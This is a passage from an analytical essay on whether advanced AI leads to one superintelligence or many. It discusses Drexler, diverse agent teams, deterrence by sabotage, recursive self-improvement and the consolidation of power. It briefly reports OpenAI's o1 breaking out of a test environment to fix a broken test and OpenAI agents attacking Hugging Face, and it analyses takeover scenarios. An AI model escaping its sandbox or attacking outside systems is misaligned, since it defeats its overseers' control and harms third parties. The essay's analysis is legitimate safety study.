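It also weakens one of the safety advantages Drexler claimed. He wanted independent services to check each other's work and considered diversity among them essential. If the service that proposes a design and the service that criticises it use the same model, they may share blind spots, like the identical judges described earlier.

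However, a general model is not necessarily a single agent. A copy that translates a letter shares no plans with a copy that writes a program. Drexler's distinction between learning and performing has also held up fairly well, since developers typically train a model and then release a fixed version for many people to use. The commercial success of general models is strong evidence against his expectation that generality would come from combining specialists, but much weaker evidence against his claim that general capability can exist without one agent that has all of it.

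By 2023 Drexler acknowledged that language models were very different from anything he had anticipated, but he thought his abstract model still fitted AI quite well. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) he returned to the original report's argument that people expect an intelligent system to preserve itself and pursue its own goals because evolution shaped every intelligence they have met. He argued that developers instead select AI systems for performing tasks, which doesn't require a drive to survive.

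*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, disagrees about what this kind of selection produces, arguing that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Its example is OpenAI's o1 model breaking out of a test environment to fix a broken test. Persistence at a task differs from a drive to survive, though the two may lead to similar behaviour if the task is long enough. Drexler's reply explains why open-ended goals need not arise by themselves better than it explains why nobody would give AIs such goals on purpose.

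### Intelligence as a social achievement

Evans and colleagues argue from history instead of engineering that the traditional picture of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence is "almost certainly wrong". In their account, earlier "intelligence explosions" came from new forms of social organisation, not from better individual minds. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let knowledge accumulate across generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any member could.

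Evans and colleagues see AI as the next step in this sequence, because language models learn from a vast record of people communicating with each other. The next intelligence explosion would then come from billions of people interacting with perhaps trillions of AI agents, with intelligence "growing like a city". They assume that intelligence will become radically more powerful, but deny that the power will belong to a single agent.

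Their history is open to dispute. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar's hypothesis connecting primate intelligence with group size is partly about brains, because primates that live in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex. Individual minds changed along with societies. Institutions also depend on what their members can learn. A chimpanzee raised in a human family would hear as much language as the children did, but it would not learn to talk as they do.

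Even if this history is right, it doesn't follow that a single AI system cannot far exceed us. Human brains changed little over the few thousand years in which writing and bureaucracy developed. People could not enlarge their brains, run them faster or copy an expert's knowledge directly into a student, so organising themselves better was almost the only way to become collectively more intelligent. AI developers can do all these things to an individual system, some of them within months.

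In a more recent study, Evans and colleagues found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, generate debates among different perspectives as they work through a problem. Nobody had trained them to do this. When the researchers strengthened this conversational pattern, the models became more accurate at hard reasoning tasks. The researchers also report that training a model only to give correct answers makes such behaviour more common.

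This is good evidence that debate helps reasoning. But the debates took place inside single models, so the benefits of a society do not always require separate systems. If one system can contain an effective society, a superintelligence could be a single agent with a society inside it. Evans and colleagues accept that social reasoning can occur "within a single mind", so they have little basis for ruling out a superintelligent mind.

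They add that humans will stay in the loop, working in "centaur" teams with AI. History can't establish this either, since until recently only humans could be members of institutions. The chess teams that Gwern describes were also centaurs, and the human contribution shrank to preparing opening moves. Chess is a narrow game with a clear winner, and people may contribute for much longer where they disagree about what counts as success. But the chess example shows that a partnership that works at first may not last.

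In *Holos*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical reason to expect AGI from an ecosystem of agents. Their platform, also called Holos, is designed to host millions of specialised agents and assign tasks through a market-like system. They appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that no learning algorithm outperforms all others on average across every possible task. They infer that a single model is unlikely to cope with the diversity of the real world.

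The theorem doesn't support that conclusion, because a group of agents is also a way of learning, so the theorem applies to it too. Suppose a sequence begins 0, 0, 0, and we treat 0 and 1 as equally likely to come next. Any prediction then has a 50% chance of being right, whether one model makes it or a million agents vote on it. Learning is possible only because the real world has patterns, and a single system can exploit those too. Nie and colleagues may still be right that specialists are useful, but they need evidence from real tasks to show it.

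Evans and colleagues fear that picturing superintelligence as a single mind will lead to policies against "a technology that may never exist". They would rather build institutions for AI, with defined roles like those in a courtroom, and give governments AI systems to check those of private companies. These proposals are reasonable even if a single superintelligent mind is possible.

### Diverse teams and scientific discovery

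Singer and Garzino Demo also write about many AIs instead of one, but they focus more narrowly on how AI could make deep scientific discoveries. They define "the ambitious project of AI" as building systems that surpass human intellectual ability in all arenas. They say they are optimistic about the project and conclude that it is reachable, but "only if we see it as fundamentally many, not one".

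This conclusion recommends an architecture for superintelligence. It does not deny high capability or the incentive to pursue it. It does deny that a single model is the way to get there, and the argument for this runs roughly as follows:

- Hard problems contain many approaches that look promising but lead nowhere, and nobody can reliably identify them in advance.
- Any single model has particular training and a particular structure, so it tends to fail in particular ways.
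- Models that developers build or train differently will fail in different ways, so one can continue where another gets stuck.
- AI agents can disagree without the personal friction that makes diverse human teams costly.

The premise about hard problems is plausible and supports trying many approaches. Singer and Garzino Demo give the Wright brothers as an example. Critics of AI have argued that a language model trained on late nineteenth-century evidence would have declared powered flight impossible. Singer and Garzino Demo reply that innovation depends on communities, which can let a few members pursue ideas that will probably fail.

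A single system could also pursue long shots, however. Suppose there are 20 approaches to a problem, each with an independent 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, whether 20 agents try one approach each or one system tries all of them. The single system would only need to be willing to spend resources on ideas it thought would probably fail.

Singer and Garzino Demo don't think it is enough to ask one model to play devil's advocate. If its training data lacks a fact about a chemical interaction, for example, the critics it imagines will lack that fact too. They also reject "mixture of experts" models, which send each piece of text to a few of many internal components. The components learn together from a single measure of error, so they are likely to share blind spots.

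But they list three ways to make agents diverse, and two of them work with copies of one model. Developers can add randomness to the copies' choice of words, or tell one copy to reason like an economist and another like a political theorist. Only the remaining way, varying the models' training data or structure, requires different models. The case for many models therefore depends on how much of the benefit of diversity comes from those differences in training data or structure, which is an empirical question.

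Their claim that AI teams avoid most of the problems that disagreement causes is also too strong. AI agents may not resent each other, but the experiments described earlier suggest that they still find it difficult to coordinate.

Some of the teams that Singer and Garzino Demo recommend are more plural than others. In one design, a "Principal Investigator" agent divides a problem into parts, assigns them to specialists and combines the results. One company could own the whole team and direct it at a chosen task, so for many purposes the team would be a single system. In another design, independent groups would form a genuine community, publishing results in a shared database and trying to replicate each other's work, much as human scientists do. A developer who followed the advice could build either one, and either could be superintelligent.

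So diverse teams are an alternative to one way of building superintelligence. The history of science gives some reason to think they will help, but to justify "only if", Singer and Garzino Demo would have to show that no single system could search as widely, however much computation it had.

### Rivals that deter each other

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a situation in which states deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI.

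The mechanism needs four things to be true:

- A state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has a great deal to lose by letting it continue.
- The state can tell in time that the rival is getting close.
- The state can stop or seriously delay the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.
- The rival expects this response, and so does not make the attempt.

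According to this argument, there is no incentive to build a superintelligence, or at least not to build one alone and quickly. The argument rests on the premise that superintelligence is possible and would be enormously powerful, since nobody would risk a war over a minor improvement in AI. It requires multiple powers but not many AI systems, so two states with one advanced AI each would be enough.

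People who disagree about whether a state could control a superintelligence still agree that its rivals have much to lose. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect the first state with a superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to stop every other AI programme by threats or force. Supporters of the "extinction doctrine" expect the builder to lose control of the superintelligence, with catastrophic results for everyone. Either expectation gives a rival state a strong reason to intervene.

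But states that believe a superintelligence would let its owner neutralise all opponents have a reason to race for one as well as to stop their rivals. A government that thinks it can finish before anyone notices has a great deal to gain by trying. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on how well states can detect and disrupt each other's projects.

A simple model shows why this is difficult. Let $q$ be the probability, in a state's judgement, that a rival's project is about to produce a superintelligence. Let $L$ be the loss the state would suffer if that happened, and $C$ the cost of sabotage, including the rival's retaliation. If sabotage always works, it is worthwhile when

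$$qL > C$$

Suppose $L$ is 100 and $C$ is 20. The state should attack whenever it thinks the probability is above 20%. A rival that hides its progress well enough to keep the estimate at 15% is safe from attack, even if it is about to succeed. The state will also attack a harmless project that looks 25% likely to succeed. If sabotage works only half the time, the threshold rises to 40%, and more of the dangerous projects escape attack.

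Raising the stakes makes deterrence stronger but also more dangerous. If $L$ is 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls from 20% to 2%, so states should attack even projects that are almost certainly harmless. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* similarly argues that the mere prospect of one group taking over could provoke rivals into a catastrophic pre-emptive attack. But if the rival has nuclear weapons and would use them in response, $C$ could exceed $L$, in which case the state should never attack and its threats are not credible.

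Critics have also attacked the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power can wait until it is attacked and then retaliate, if enough of its weapons survive. Retaliation would be useless against a superintelligence that had already given its owner control, so saboteurs would have to act first, on uncertain evidence about someone else's research. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show whether the researchers inside have discovered a much better algorithm. A state could also spread its computing over many sites or put it underground. Sabotage might then delay the research by only a few months at a time and would have to continue indefinitely.

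Deterrence would be useful even if it only delayed superintelligence, because states might use the time to negotiate or to make AI safer. But they would still have the same technology, the same rivals, and a reason to try again whenever detection failed. Deterrence would also do little to stop the leading powers if they all agreed to build superintelligence together.

The deterrence argument is also hard to reconcile with Drexler's. Saboteurs need a recognisable project and moment to attack. If superhuman capability arrives gradually, through thousands of services that companies already use for ordinary work, there may be neither. A state that wanted to stop it would have to attack much of its rival's economy, and probably do without many of the same services itself.

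## Many systems as a precursor to superintelligence

States have a reason to deter each other's AI projects only if they expect advanced AI to lead to superintelligence. Many people expect this because AI systems near the human level could take over the research that improves AI. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Many AI systems near the human level will exist before any superintelligence does.
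2. Together, these systems will be able to do AI research.
3. Their research will raise AI capability faster than further progress gets harder.
4. Nobody will stop them.
5. Therefore, at least one system will become superintelligent.

The argument doesn't require the systems to have different owners or goals. It applies equally to a million copies of one system under a single operator and to many competing systems.

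### Patchwork AGI

If a developer trains an AGI, there will probably soon be many copies of it, because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from an organisation that studies advanced AI, estimates that the computing power used to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies. Forethought expects that number to reach many millions within a few years.

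The first AGIs might be too expensive to run in such numbers. If each one took thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million of them would do only as much work as a few thousand experts. But better software would reduce the cost, so the expense would probably delay the large population rather than prevent it.

General intelligence could also appear first in a network of narrower agents, the "patchwork AGI" mentioned earlier. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, gives the example of a financial report. One agent finds market news and company filings, another extracts the revenue and profit figures, and another writes code to analyse the trends. A coordinator divides up the work and writes the summary. None of the agents could produce the report alone. A patchwork AGI would need enough of these combinations to cover everything people can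 routinely do.

The researchers' reasons are largely economic. The best model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough, which creates demand for many specialised agents. Shared communication standards make it easier for these agents to find each other and exchange work. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and its general intelligence will come later.

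A network could become generally intelligent gradually, as it gains skills, or suddenly, if someone introduces a much better program for assigning tasks. People might not notice, because developers test individual systems and not the whole network. The researchers therefore suggest monitoring the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, how quickly new combinations of agents produce new abilities, and whether agents form stable clusters that exchange a lot of information.

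The researchers would still count a network that included people as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow or physical tasks.

Parts of the case for a patchwork are already out of date. The researchers pointed out that most models could handle only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) estimates that the tasks an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completes half the time take a person at least 16 hours. As single models become more general, they leave fewer gaps for other agents to fill.

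But the first premise doesn't require a patchwork, because copies of a single AGI would be enough. The premise would be false if one training run took a system from well below human level to far above it, leaving no time for a population of human-level systems to exist. AI capability has grown quickly but not in jumps of that size, so the premise is probably true.

### AI doing AI research

Most measurements of how much AI research AI systems can do come from the companies that build them. Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate.

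OpenAI (September 2026) announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks a skilled researcher would take a few days to do. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security (September 2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) collects several other measurements. Anthropic's researchers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code measure the volume of work but are weak evidence of how much it improved the next model.

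Anthropic also compared Claude with human researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. This result is more relevant than evidence about code, since people often argue that AI will lack the judgement to direct research, though it comes from a company testing its own product.

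In an independent check, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of their results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Two cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, but they are a good reason not to treat the companies' figures as evidence that AI can do the whole job of research.

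Benchmarks show the same unevenness. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging. AI can therefore already do a large part of AI research, and that part is growing. The second premise requires AI to do more than this if the systems have to work without people.

In these measurements, the systems doing AI research are mostly copies of a few models, working inside the companies that own them. The systems that could produce a superintelligence may therefore be much more like the million copies under one operator than like a market of rivals.

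That population could grow very quickly. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models grows 2.5-fold. Together these would let research effort from AI grow about 25-fold a year, compared with less than 5% for human research effort. If AI and people each provided one unit of effort at the start of a year, AI would provide about 25 by the end and people about 1.04, making the total about 13 times as large.

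### Returns to research effort

Thirteen times as much effort might make progress less than 13 times as fast, because researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first. Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. The hardware is fixed, but the papers make the software more efficient. Each time efficiency doubles, the same hardware can run twice as many AIs.

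| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed if progress gets harder quickly | Time | Papers needed if it gets harder slowly | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the extra AIs don't make up for the added difficulty, and progress slows. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, progress accelerates even though each doubling is still harder than the last. The doubling times then add up to eight months, at which point progress in the model becomes infinite. Physical limits would prevent this, but they might not take effect until AI had become far more capable.

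The returns to research effort, $r$, measure how many times the level of software, $A$, doubles when the total research done so far, $S$, doubles. This means $A$ is proportional to $S^r$.

Suppose AI does all the research on fixed hardware. Software that is twice as good then provides twice as much research effort, so $S$ grows by an amount proportional to $A$ each month. Its growth rate is therefore proportional to $A/S$. The growth rate of $A$ is $r$ times the growth rate of $S$, and $S$ is proportional to $A^{1/r}$, so

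$$\text{growth rate of } A \;\propto\; \frac{A}{A^{1/r}} = A^{1-1/r}$$

Each doubling of $A$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{1-1/r}$.

| $r$ | Growth rate after each doubling of $A$ | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.74 times as high | 35% longer |
| 1 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | 1.12 times as high | 11% shorter |
| 3 | 1.59 times as high | 37% shorter |

These figures match Forethought's example for $r = 0.7$, where each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. If the first takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The formula leaves out the "stepping on toes" effect, in which researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. That effect would matter a great deal with millions of AI researchers.

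The example also shows that the third premise is stronger than the conclusion requires. Even with $r$ at 0.7, software becomes about 30 times as good in ten months. Progress then slows, but in this model it never stops, so the systems would eventually reach any finite level of ability. An $r$ below 1 is therefore much weaker evidence against superintelligence than against a sudden explosion.

#### Estimates of r

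Researchers estimate $r$ by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Forethought reports estimates from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. The median estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.8 and 2.4. Central estimates for other software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for learning games from limited data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Preliminary work by Epoch AI suggested that $r$ was at least as high for language models as for image recognition.

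Cunningham and colleagues use an $r$ of about 1 for modern AI. They assume that algorithmic efficiency (the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level) and research effort both triple every year, so $r$ is $\ln 3/\ln 3 = 1$. But one of the estimates they cite has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year. With the same growth in effort, $r$ would be $\ln 10/\ln 3$, or about 2.1. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would lower $r$.

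The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether $r$ is above or below 1. The models can make these numbers look more certain than they are. A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a related analysis, complained that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses from five AI lab employees.

#### Before AI does all the research

The formula assumes that AI has replaced human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would sustain its own acceleration even if people still did some of the work. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.

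If $r$ is 1, progress accelerates by itself only when doubling algorithmic efficiency more than doubles research effort. Each of those 4.5 points therefore has to raise research effort by about 15%.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If Anthropic's researchers have since become four times as productive, each point added about 9% to their productivity, because $1.09^{16}$ is about 4. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by only about 50%.

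Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. With a twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey, each point would have added only about 4%. They conclude that AI progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration, but each point's contribution is probably rising.

This conclusion depends heavily on $r$. If $r$ were 2.1, the threshold would be about 7% a point instead of 15%, and a gain of 9% would already exceed it. The calculation is more useful for identifying what AI companies should measure than for judging the present situation.

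### Compute, experiments and data

AI research depends on experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computing power. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that the simple model overstates the case for an explosion if better software does not greatly reduce the computing power these experiments need. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. As Amdahl's law implies, time spent waiting for experiments would limit the overall speed-up, however fast AI researchers could think.

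Forethought replies that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training more efficient too. This reply holds if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. But Gundlach and colleagues, discussed by Cunningham and colleagues, found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. Some of the best ideas may therefore help only developers with enough computing power to use them.

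Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals $T$ times the smaller of $A$ and $T$, where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $T$ is the computing power used for training. If $T$ is 10, raising $A$ from 5 to 10 raises capability from 50 to 100. Raising $A$ further, to 1,000, leaves capability at 100 because the developer has too little computing power to use the better algorithms.

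This objection is strongest if hardware is fixed, which it won't be. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs could grow by a factor of about 10,000 before reaching limits such as electricity supply. More hardware could therefore make AI much more capable even if better software alone could not, though more slowly than a software intelligence explosion would.

Time is another limit. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the delay between discovering an improvement and having a new AI system that can use it for research. In this model, AI progress amplifies itself when each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size, after allowing for the growing difficulty of research.

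Suppose each improvement leads to 1.5 more, and developing a new system takes six months. The effect of the original improvement can then grow by at most a factor of 1.5 every six months, or 2.25 a year, however many AI researchers there are. To go faster, developers would have to shorten the development cycle or make each improvement lead to more than 1.5 others.

A shortage of good data could also slow progress. Some researchers think most of what looks like progress in algorithms is really progress in data, while others think better algorithms let developers get more from the data they have. AI systems might be able to create their own training tasks, but this is easiest where a computer can check the answers.

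This unevenness could prevent superintelligence as well as delay it. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities, such as programming, mathematics and optimising algorithms, than in broad ones. A population of AIs could become superhuman at making code run faster but remain mediocre at diplomacy or running a hospital, in which case it would not be a superintelligence. Narrow progress might still spread to other capabilities, for example if AI researchers discovered a way for models to learn new skills from very few examples.

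Better software does not have to produce one better system either. In Forethought's example, the AIs become more numerous but never more intelligent, so the result is at most a collective superintelligence. Developers can usually use efficiency gains to build larger and more capable models instead, and they tend to prefer this. The conclusion that at least one *system* becomes superintelligent is therefore plausible, but it depends on how developers choose to use those gains.

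### Competition and restraint

The last premise is that nobody stops the process. Forethought similarly assumes in its forecasts that AI companies will pursue what they see as their own short-term interests, though it hopes they will coordinate instead.

Competition can make restraint harder because a company that pauses may lose customers to its rivals without slowing AI much overall. The number of companies that have to hold back also matters. Suppose ten developers could each build a superintelligence, and each has an independent 90% chance of holding back. The chance that all ten hold back is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. Real companies watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent, and an agreement could greatly improve the odds.

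In February 2026, Anthropic removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This is fairly direct evidence that competition weakens restraint, because the new policy makes pausing depend on how close competitors are.

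Companies did pause some training later in the year. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It released a new model on 1 September.

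On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. A company can bring in evaluators by itself without falling behind, but it could fall far behind if it slowed down and its rivals didn't. Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

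OpenAI made a larger sacrifice at the end of the month. The Associated Press (September 2026) reported that it had paused training its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters (September 2026) reported that it had also shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, but restricted initial access.

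Governments did not impose a slower pace. On 29 September President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. He and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court.

These events show that companies can show restraint despite competition, since OpenAI gave up a planned release even though its rivals could benefit. But each pause covered only one company, usually followed a specific failure, and left other companies free to continue. None of the companies was trying to keep AI permanently below superintelligence, and a pause that ends once the safeguards are good enough only delays progress toward it.

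Forethought suggests that people might obstruct AI when progress seems too fast and remove the obstacles when it seems too slow, much as governments imposed lockdowns when COVID spread quickly and lifted them when it slowed. The pauses of 2026 fit this pattern so far, but a few months is too little time to establish it.

Other people may slow AI even if the companies do not. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. This could matter a great deal if progress continues to depend on more computing power, but it would matter less if better software alone could sustain progress or if companies could build elsewhere.

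### Coming first and being a cause

Even if many AI systems come first, they may not cause superintelligence. They are a cause if superintelligence would arrive later, or not at all, without them.

*From AGI to ASI* allows its four pathways to run in parallel, and they differ in how much earlier AI systems contribute to superintelligence. Human researchers could in principle produce a superintelligence by training a much larger model or discovering a new kind of AI, with little contribution from the millions of weaker AIs that might already be answering customers' questions. In recursive improvement, the earlier systems help cause superintelligence by doing the research. If several pathways operate at once, the earlier systems might make superintelligence arrive some years sooner without being necessary for it.

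Many AI systems could also contribute to the development of superintelligence by earning money. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic feedback loop in which more capable AI produces more revenue, which pays for the computing power and data needed to make AI more capable still. An AI that only handles insurance claims could help fund a superintelligence this way. At present, investors provide much of the money, so the loop depends partly on what they expect AI to earn later.

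Burtsev adds that a group of laboratories can amplify progress even when none of them could do so alone. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 of a further improvement there and 0.4 of one at its rival, which reads the research or hires the staff. The effect shrinks from 1 to 0.7 and then 0.49 in a laboratory on its own, but across both it grows from 1 to 1.1 and then 1.21.

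Having many research groups plays a causal role in this example, but the amplification comes from sharing improvements, not from dividing power. If one company bought both laboratories and kept the same exchange of ideas, the total would still grow. So the example doesn't show that a multipolar world is more likely than a unipolar one to produce superintelligence.

The causal claim is therefore much stronger for AI systems that do research than for AI systems in general. A world with a thousand copies of an AI system working on better algorithms could be closer to superintelligence than one with a billion copies booking holidays.

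### How to tell that a world of many systems has stopped short

If AI capability stopped rising before it reached superintelligence, a world of many AI systems would be an alternative to superintelligence rather than a precursor. The number of systems would not show whether this had happened, because AI could keep spreading as it got cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost a little under $1,000 in ten years, even if the best models never improved. AI could therefore reach every office and home while remaining well short of superintelligence.

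Better evidence would come from AI research itself. If AI did more and more of the research while each doubling of algorithmic efficiency took longer than the last, the returns to research effort would probably be too low for an intelligence explosion. The evidence of a limit would be stronger if the best systems also stopped improving while companies kept adding computing power, because a plateau after companies had stopped buying chips might only mean that they had run out of money.

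If the best single model stopped improving but teams of agents kept completing harder tasks, a collective superintelligence could still emerge. Researchers would therefore have to test groups of agents as well as individual models. The monitoring that DeepMind's researchers proposed for a patchwork AGI would also be useful.

A plateau could still be temporary. Burtsev shows that self-amplifying progress can end as one approach to AI runs out of easy improvements. In an illustrative version of his model, capability starts at 0, AGI is at 0.5, superintelligence is at 0.8, and the limit of the current approach is 1. Each improvement initially leads to 2.5 further improvements, and this number falls steadily to zero at the limit. It drops below 1 at a capability of 0.6, between AGI and superintelligence. Progress could continue after that, but it would no longer amplify itself. A new kind of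 AI could then raise the limit and restart the process.

Fast progress does not prove self-amplification either, since a company can improve its models quickly just by spending more. In Burtsev's model, self-amplification may also begin long before it shows in the pace of progress. A few slow years would therefore be weak evidence that AI had stopped short of superintelligence, but a plateau that lasted through several generations of models and serious attempts at new approaches would be much stronger evidence.

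If AI stopped short of superintelligence because people had restrained it, we could infer little from the plateau itself about how long it would last. We would need to know whether inspectors could detect a secret project, and whether companies and governments kept to the limits even when breaking them would have given them a large lead.

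## Whether several superintelligences would remain several

If AI development does not stop short of superintelligence, several developers could build superintelligences at about the same time. The world would then be multipolar, as some people had expected, but perhaps not for long. Even a multipolar world of superintelligences can be a precursor to a singleton.

Whether several superintelligences would remain several is a separate question from whether many AI systems would lead to superintelligence. Someone could be sure that AI will greatly exceed human abilities and still expect power to stay divided for centuries. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) describes a multipolar scenario in which AI progress stalls before any system can dominate the rest, perhaps because of a treaty. A singleton could still emerge later in this scenario, since the balance of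 power could shift.

### Decisive strategic advantage

A lead in AI produces a singleton only if its holder can turn it into control. Bostrom calls a large enough lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other advantages for complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* more specifically requires an effective countermeasure to every possible move by an opponent. A chess player in a winning position has this kind of advantage, because they can answer any move and still win. The standard is much harder to meet in world politics, where opponents can hide their forces and make alliances.

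*Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes a partial advantage from a complete one. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue its adversaries, but they could still deter it with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overcome nuclear deterrence too, for example by locating every submarine that carries nuclear missiles. Only a strategic monopoly would make the world unipolar, so a superintelligence could be far more capable than its rivals and still have to bargain with them.

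The paper also compares a country that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. This comparison doesn't cover a world where several parties have superintelligence. It also leaves out that the conquistadors won with the help of many thousands of indigenous allies, who were enemies of the Aztecs, and of smallpox, which killed much of the population. The leading power may therefore need divided opponents, even when it has much better technology.

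In international relations, "anarchy" means that no authority stands above states. A state with a decisive advantage could replace this anarchy with a hierarchy, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). The paper allows that superintelligence might instead develop slowly, giving states and societies time to adapt.

A group could have a decisive advantage and not use it. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* considers it implausible, though, that several groups would have one at different times and none would use it to entrench its influence. The United States is a possible counterexample, because it was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to take over the world. But it had few bombs for much of that time, so it may never have had a decisive advantage. A superintelligence with goals of its own might also lack the political and moral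 reasons that restrained the American government.

### Conquest, scale and treaty

Bostrom described three ways many powerful AIs could come under a single decision-making agency after the transition to advanced AI. One of them might conquer the others, economies of scale might favour ever larger units, or the AIs might unite by treaty.

Even if the superintelligences start out evenly matched, one could still conquer the others, because research continues and any new technology could give one of them a decisive advantage. Suppose the chance of such a breakthrough is 5% in each decade. The chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and over five centuries it is about 92%. If singletons last once they form, only one has to form for the balance to end permanently. But the chance per decade could fall towards zero as the superintelligences run out of important things to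 discover.

Economies of scale could concentrate power gradually. Bostrom pointed out that an organisation made of copies with the same goals would avoid many of the conflicts of interest found in human organisations, so it could grow much larger before its size became a disadvantage.

Economies of scale lead to a singleton only if size continues to increase the rate of growth. Suppose one superintelligence has 60% of the world's resources and its only rival has 40%. If both grow by 20% a year, the larger one will always have 1.5 times as much. If the larger one grows by 20% a year and the smaller by only 10%, the larger one will have about ten times as much after 22 years.

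Economists have debated a version of this question for today's AI industry, and some have warned that it may be a natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than several could. Training a leading model is expensive but using it is cheap, and a company with more users collects more data. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly*, a forthcoming article that PhilPeople lists under the philosopher Simon Goldstein, rejects this conclusion. Even if AI is a natural monopoly, dominating the market would fall far short of controlling the world. Railway monopolies, for example, still had to obey governments.

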